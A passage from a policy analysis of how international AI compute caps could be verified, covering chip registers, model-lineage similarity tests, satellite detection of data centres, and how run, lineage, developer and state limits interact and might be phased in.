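A successful rerun shows that the declared training took place. To rule out undeclared training at the same site, inspectors also need to know what the chips did the rest of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres keep a register of all chip activity. Inspectors would verify as many entries as they could, then check whether the unverified hours were enough for a banned run.

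Ruling out a banned run gets much harder as the data centre grows. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours. If a banned run needs 280,000, inspectors have to account for at least 61% of those hours. A centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours, so they have to account for 99.6%. Unverified hours from different months also add up, since a developer can spread a run over several months.

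### Does the model have an undeclared parent?

A lineage total can be wrong even when every figure in it is accurate, because the register may leave out a parent model. Good records of parentage are rare today. Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to name a model's parent and doesn't verify the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face.

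A dispute in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to verify a model's lineage. An anonymous group argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

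Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, to make such comparisons routine. It works because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the statistical pattern in a model's weights intact. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with a library of 37 base models. In the main test, it correctly identified the parent of each of the 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

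These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. The tool also found no match between SOLAR-10.7B and its parent, a 32-layer model that SOLAR's developers had expanded to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected this and left the model out of the main score. The miss would be serious for a lineage cap, because an expanded model should count its parent's compute.

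A checker could also mistake a shared recipe for shared weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models, some unrelated, some from the same series but different in size, and some descended from the same base model. Three earlier weight tests could detect a shared base but couldn't reliably distinguish models in the same series from unrelated ones. The paper's method separated all three groups more clearly.

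The older tests' weakness matters little for a cap that follows inherited weights, because two sizes of a model that a developer trained separately from random weights aren't ancestors of each other. It matters more that two fine-tuned versions of one base also look related, although neither is the other's parent. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so inspectors would still need dates and training records to work out which model came first.

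If a developer keeps its weights secret, inspectors can compare the models' answers instead. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then tests whether the other model makes the same mistakes. Choosing the questions requires the suspected parent's token probabilities, but the test requires only answers from the other model.

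They tried this on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models; 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set to give 1% false matches, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs. At that rate, inspectors who compared a new model with 100 unrelated older ones would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match. They would also miss about one real relationship in eight.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the sole basis for enforcement. They also assume that nobody has altered the model to avoid detection, which a regulator enforcing a cap couldn't take for granted.

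Some models have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them from a list of candidates. The method tests whether any candidate is significantly more similar to the target than the rest. If so, it sets the closest one aside as a likely ancestor and repeats the test until none stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. The benchmark contained 455 models with at most 3 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

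Qiu and colleagues also use their method to support claims that a model doesn't derive from any of the listed candidates. Of these tests, this one comes closest to certifying that a model has no undeclared parent, but it covers only the models on the list, which wouldn't include one that another company trained and never published.

Merged models have the same problem. For one merge with a published recipe, modelDNA estimated the shares of the three parents to within about one percentage point, but someone had to name the candidate parents first. No test based on weights can detect distillation, because the student model inherits none of the teacher's weights.

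Developers should record the order in which a run uses its training examples, which takes little effort and would help them prove that someone had reused their model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model, or even a piece of text, derives from a particular training run. It looks for a correlation between the model's behaviour and the order of the run's training examples. If that order was random, an unrelated model shouldn't show the correlation.

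None of these tests can prove that a model has no hidden parent, so it makes more sense to require the developer to show where its weights came from. The developer could register the random starting weights before training and save checkpoints throughout. Inspectors would then repeat the first stretch of training and randomly chosen later ones to confirm that the finished model came from those starting weights. For older models without such records, the regulator would have only the similarity tests.

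### How many chips can outsiders find?

All of these checks apply only to chips and models that inspectors know about. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the chips in its worldwide count to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced only 15%, about 3 million, to known sites. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources, so governments could probably locate many more chips.

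Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about a quarter to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these chips are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each is about as fast as an H100, they could do ten times as much training in a year as the country's 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

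Satellites can help find large sites. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones use the same kind as hospitals and supermarkets. Intelligence agencies may do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could detect.

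A site can be too small to identify reliably in satellite images but still large enough to exceed a per-run cap quickly.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Can satellites recognise the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Not reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | No |
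| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | No |

The last row is the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and runs at 50% utilisation. Sixteen H100s would then perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s together and take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A lower limit would slow illegal training further, but inspectors would have to find many more small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips, though they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

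Governments would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into a declared facility and register it. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find undeclared clusters of between 16 and about 10,000 chips. If governments also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only need to search for undeclared chips made before the treaty began.

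### What could inspectors check today?

A developer's total is the easiest to check with existing records, at least as an upper limit. Large companies already keep careful accounts of their chips and cloud bills because compute costs so much, and a government can order an audit of a company under its jurisdiction. Separating training from other work is hard, but it would help to presume that unexplained chip time is training, as suggested for states.

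National totals allow a similar check, but the auditor is a foreign government with much less access. Inspectors could already count the chips at declared sites and calculate the most computation those chips could perform in a year. They couldn't yet rule out a large undeclared stock, so a national budget would be enforceable only to within a wide margin.

A per-run cap is enforceable today at declared facilities if inspectors are there before training starts and the law allows for measurement error. It is much harder to enforce at undeclared sites too small to recognise in satellite images.

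A lineage cap needs all the records of a per-run cap, plus a reliable history of the weights. Regulators could require that history for new models immediately and use the similarity tests to decide which declarations to investigate. For most existing models, they would have to accept the developer's account or assume that the model has already used its allowance.

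## Can several units be used together?

Many of the records for one unit also serve the others, so a regulator could apply several caps at once. To see how the caps would interact, suppose that in one year a developer trains a teacher model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and runs small experiments that total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, partly on the teacher's outputs, and post-trains it with 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Assume that running the teacher takes negligible compute and that the country has two such developers.

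| Unit | What it adds up | Total (FLOP) | Against a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The teacher, which is the largest run | 8 × 10^23 | Under |
| Lineage, by weights | Base model and post-training | 6.8 × 10^23 | Under |
| Lineage, with the teacher's training | Base model, post-training and teacher | 1.48 × 10^24 | 48% over |
| Developer | Everything the developer trained | 2.68 × 10^24 | 2.7 times the limit |
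| State-year | Everything both developers trained | 5.36 × 10^24 | 5.4 times the limit |

Even the first row is debatable. If the experiments formed one large hyperparameter search, the MIRI draft could count them as a single run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be illegal.

No single limit works for all these units. If the whole country could use only 10^24 FLOP a year, each developer would get 5 × 10^23, which isn't enough for the base model. To make the programme legal under every unit, the limit would have to rise to 5.36 × 10^24. A per-run limit that high would allow a model with more training compute than DeepSeek's R1. A sensible national total also depends on the number of developers, which doesn't affect how much compute makes one model dangerous.

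### How the limits cover each other's gaps

Suppose the law sets separate limits of 10^24 FLOP for each run and each lineage (counted by weights), 3 × 10^24 a year for each developer, and 6 × 10^24 a year for the state. Both developers then comply with all four limits. The table shows four other ways of using compute, assuming nobody else in the country trains anything that year.

| What happens | Run cap | Lineage cap | Developer cap | State cap |
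|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model takes 2.5 × 10^24 in a single run | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| The same model takes 2.5 × 10^24 in three equal runs | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| One company trains 12 unrelated models with 9 × 10^23 each | Legal | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Four independent companies train three of those models each | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

A run or lineage cap limits the largest model, and a developer or state cap limits how much work can be done below that limit. The only pair that forbids all four is a lineage cap with a state cap.

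Adding a per-run cap to a lineage cap changes little if both use the same number, because any run above 10^24 FLOP produces a model whose lineage total is also above 10^24. The run is still the natural unit for advance approval, and a per-run limit is a useful fallback for old models with no reliable history. Using runs in these two ways adds little paperwork, since a lineage total already requires a record of every run.

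A lineage cap and a developer cap each add a separate restriction only if both are low enough to matter. With an allowance of 10^26 FLOP a year, a developer could train a hundred models to the lineage limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the allowance were 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the lineage cap would start to matter only in the third year of training the same weights, even if the developer used its whole allowance on that one model.

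Developer and state caps overlap the most. If a government divides its 6 × 10^24 FLOP into company allowances, those allowances are how it keeps its commitment to other governments. They also prevent one company from using the whole national total. The two limits can conflict when different authorities set them separately. If a third developer with the same programme appeared, the country would reach 8.04 × 10^24 FLOP and break its commitment, even though all three companies had obeyed the law.

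Some theoretical evidence suggests that a second restriction can add very little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, where developing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by less than one further percentage point. However, the regulator in the model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so cutting research can help only a little, and a treaty meant to delay AI for decades would not include that limit.

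### Combinations already proposed

The MIRI draft combines run limits with chip monitoring and research restrictions. Scher and colleagues argue that capabilities come from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let AI improve through the other. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate, so the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

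The chip monitoring also helps enforce the research restrictions, because inspectors who find an unapproved technique in a run's code have evidence that somebody did forbidden research. The drawback is that a government has to police research as well as chips, though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

Most treaty proposals rely on similar records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a register of where chips are and five require reports on how owners use them. They also warn that enforcement gets more expensive as a compute threshold falls, because more people can break the rules.

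Under all four units, a developer can still get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute to work on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute threshold it examined attaches duties to training and none to running a model. Aguirre would cover this gap by banning any model that exceeds either his training cap or his speed limit for running systems. He would also hold developers strictly liable for highly capable, general and autonomous systems, unless those systems stay at or below a tenth of both limits. The speed limit adds protection, but unlike a training cap, it requires constant monitoring of deployed systems.

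Casper and colleagues propose separate triggers for compute and cost, either of which would bring a developer under regulation. With only a compute trigger, a developer could stay below the threshold by paying people to write text instead of generating it with a model, which costs less but takes far more compute. With only a cost trigger, it could do the reverse. California's SB 1047 covered a new model only if it exceeded both a compute and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid the bill by staying below either.

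Cost records can also serve as a rough check for false compute figures. At the mid-range price of $2.2 million for 10^24 FLOP, the example programme costs about $5.9 million. If the developer reported only 10^24 FLOP, auditors would ask how it spent the rest of the money. But on the most expensive assumptions about chips, 10^24 FLOP alone could cost about $5.6 million, so the developer could plausibly explain the spending. A cost limit would work better as a trigger for audits than as a ban, because a ban would penalise developers for paying people for good data.

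Other proposals pair a compute cap with a rule about which models a company may use. Under a six-month deployment lag, for example, a company could use only models at least six months old for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap on research compute is about as good as a lag or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits. Combining them makes more sense as AI does more of the research, since a compute cap alone doesn't stop a company from using its newest model to design better experiments.

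OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A loss limit accounts for better algorithms, which a FLOP limit misses. But as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a loss limit, since a model that never used the letter Z would predict text worse but could still be extremely capable. They would accept a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules. It could reasonably be combined with a lineage cap, which would count the 8 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training in the example that a loss limit would ignore.

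### What does each extra limit cost?

If several limits apply, one model can have several official compute counts. The narrowest rule, which follows weights alone, gives the example's finished model 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre's rule gives 1.48 × 10^24, because it includes the teacher but leaves out trials that people discard by their own judgement. If an AI agent discarded the trials, they would presumably count. Casper and colleagues count everything a project uses, which could bring the total to 2.68 × 10^24. Each figure is accurate under its own rule, but a minister who hears all three will reasonably ask which is right. The law would have to fix one definition for each limit and require the unit to be stated with every published total.

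More limits also mean more chances to accuse a developer wrongly. If a developer is close to four limits and each count has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, the chance of at least one false breach is about 19%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the errors would often share a cause, such as a mistake in the chip logs.

A developer cap that covers only capabilities work can also lead to disputes over which activities count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and for serving customers. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, and they would drop some of the exemptions if these proved too hard to judge.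 This is sensible for a cap because exempting a capabilities project by mistake could defeat the cap's purpose, while wrongly counting a safety project takes some compute from the developer.

The paperwork would burden small developers most. If keeping records for all four units cost $100,000 a year, it would add less than 2% to the example programme's compute bill. For a university doing one run of 10^22 FLOP for about $22,000, it would cost more than four times as much as the training. Developers below a modest yearly total, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, could therefore skip the developer ledger and record only each model's parents and added compute, because the next user of the weights would need both.

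Larger developers could file a single itemised list. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the type of work, the chip type, the hours and the model involved. If each entry also gave the location, the FLOP and any parent models, a regulator could calculate all four totals from the same list. But a job missing from the list would be missing from every total, so inspectors would still have to compare the list with the records of data centres and cloud companies.

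### Which limits should come first?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that compute oversight in the EU, the United States and the UK has relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Checked compute disclosures are the obvious first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs them, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working inside the company monitor its compute figures. Larsen and Dean expect later laws to be quicker to write if companies have already built and tested the process.

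Developers should also start recording each model's parents now, even if a lineage cap is years away. An auditor can work out last year's chip use from old bills, but may never be able to trace where a set of weights came from.

A tighter cap needs better measurements before it can take effect. Aguirre would begin with a US request to stop new runs above 10^27 FLOP, then give companies about a year to register runs above 10^25. The reports could start as good-faith quarterly estimates and later become cryptographic proofs. This order works because no training run had reached 10^27 FLOP when he wrote in March 2025, so even a rough estimate could show that most developers were far below the cap. A cap at 10^24 would need better measurements from the start because many developers would be close to the limit.

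In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues describe a slower route as a possible scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first track chips and make limited declarations. They would then share the locations and capacities of their data centres each year and announce major training runs in advance. They would negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it only after these steps.

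Larsen and Dean want a developer cap much sooner, in January 2027. They say the year of delay they hope for would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. But a cap that early would need their stronger form of auditing from the start.

A workable order would be to begin with disclosures and parent records, then require approval for large runs at declared data centres and ban the largest runs. A lineage cap could follow for models whose whole history is on record. Developer caps could start once auditors had tested the distinction between capabilities work and other work, or earlier if the caps counted all training. Lifland and colleagues think it may be good for the United States to do much of this at home before seeking an international agreement. They argue that doing so would also slow Chinese companies, by leaving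 them weaker American models to distil and steal.

State totals would come last, because they require a count that covers every large data centre in the country and that other governments trust. But the chip registers they rely on should start right away. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the harder it will be to find them all.
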